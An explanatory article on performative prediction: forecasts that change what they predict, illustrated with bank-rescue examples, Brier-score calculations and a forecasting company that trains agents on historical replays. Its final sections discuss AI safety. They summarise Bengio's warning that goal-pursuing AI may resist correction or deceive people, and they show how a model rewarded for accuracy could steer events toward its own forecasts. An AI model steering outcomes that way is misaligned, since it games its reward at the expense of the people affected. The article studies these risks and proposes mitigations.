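Forecasts of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.98 are all correct once published, but publishing a forecast of 0.30 makes it wrong. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to the 1950s, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

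Other forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, so drivers switch to it and fill it up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict a patient's risk of a disease partly to prevent it. A warning of 0.60 may save the patient's life by leading to treatment that cuts the risk to 0.10, but its average Brier score would then be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5.

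If the response to a forecast changes suddenly at some threshold, there may be no single correct forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose published chance of failure is above 0.50, and 10% of rescued banks fail, compared with 80% of the others. Any forecast up to 0.50 is then too low, and any forecast above 0.50 is too high. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can still be calibrated, whatever the response. The forecaster could publish 0.500 for four banks in seven, chosen at random, and 0.501 for the other three. Half the banks would then fail, which matches both forecasts to the nearest percentage point.

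But calibration is a poor goal in this case. If the forecaster published 0.501 for every bank, the regulator would rescue them all and only 10% would fail, while the Brier score would stay at about 0.25. Perdomo warns that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Why a replay can't teach this

In Time Portal, Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 whatever probability an agent gives that event, because no depositor, regulator or trader read the agent's forecast. Training therefore rewards what Grunberg and Modigliani called *private* predictions, which have no effect on events.

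*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, describes a cycle in which a developer trains a model and its release then changes the conditions it has to predict. A replay includes the training but not the effects of the release. For the bank in the table, an agent in a replay would learn to answer 0.05, which is also a safe forecast to publish. But the penalty for a mistake in the replay would not reflect the harm of publishing it. An answer of 0.30 gets an average Brier score of 0.11 in the replay, where the bank's chance of failing stays at 0.05. Publishing the same answer on the day would raise that chance to 0.52.

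The archive contains other people's warnings and what followed them. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next morning customers queued to withdraw their savings. An agent can learn from such cases that alarming news starts bank runs. But the archive doesn't show what would have happened without the BBC's report, and journalists mostly report on banks that are already in trouble, so the agent can't easily separate the effect of a report from the effect of the trouble.

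Live trials could measure the effect of Epochal's forecasts, though not for wars or national elections. For example, a manufacturer might receive forecasts for half its suppliers, chosen at random, and none for the rest. If the forecasts helped it cut late deliveries from 30% to 20%, about 150 suppliers in each group would be enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

How much a forecast changes the outcome depends on how many people act on it. One trader acting on a private forecast of a large company's share price moves the price very little. If thousands of customers bought forecasts from the same model and acted on them in the same week, they could move the price as much as a public announcement would.

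### Are predictors safer than agents?

雷峰网 presents Epochal's project as a new approach to a dispute from November 2026 about what people should let AI do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said then that AI could write code and do research but that people must keep control of political decisions and of AI's own development. Decision support formally meets this condition because a person makes the final choice, but that person has less control in practice if they approve every recommendation because the model has usually been right.

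Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the best-known case for predictors on safety grounds. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that an AI pursuing goals in the world may resist correction or deceive people if that helps it succeed. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

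This argument only partly supports Epochal. The company wants to train agents that search, run programs and earn rewards, which is closer to the kind of system that worries Bengio, even if the agent's only output is a probability. A customer could also turn any good predictor into something like an agent by asking it which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, then carrying out that plan.

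Rewarding a predictor for accuracy might also favor forecasts that make themselves true. In the bank example, the harmless forecast of 0.05 gets an average Brier score of 0.048, while announcing a near-certain failure gets a better score of 0.020. Both forecasts are honest, but the one that destroys the bank leaves less uncertainty about the outcome.

With the risky lender, the best score even requires a false forecast. The stable forecast of 0.75 scores 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, since it raises the true chance only to 0.77, but it scores better, at 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting current conditions, from *steering*, which means changing them. Moving from 0.75 to 0.83 worsens the score of the lender's model by 0.006 through poorer fit but improves it by 0.011 through steering.

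Models that forecast world events could learn to steer events toward their predictions, but this risk is still theoretical. It would require training on live forecasts that people act on, and those forecasts would have to influence events enough to affect the training. Training in Time Portal doesn't reward steering, because nothing the agent writes can change a past event. This makes replays safer for training, but it also means agents can't learn from them how their own forecasts influence events.

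The risk could return if Epochal trained its model on customers' live decisions. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed hiding some forecasts at random and rewarding the model only for those. Nobody can act on a hidden forecast, so it can't be self-fulfilling. But if the developer hid one forecast in ten, the model would learn from only a tenth of its forecasts, and customers would get estimates of what would happen if nobody read the forecasts.
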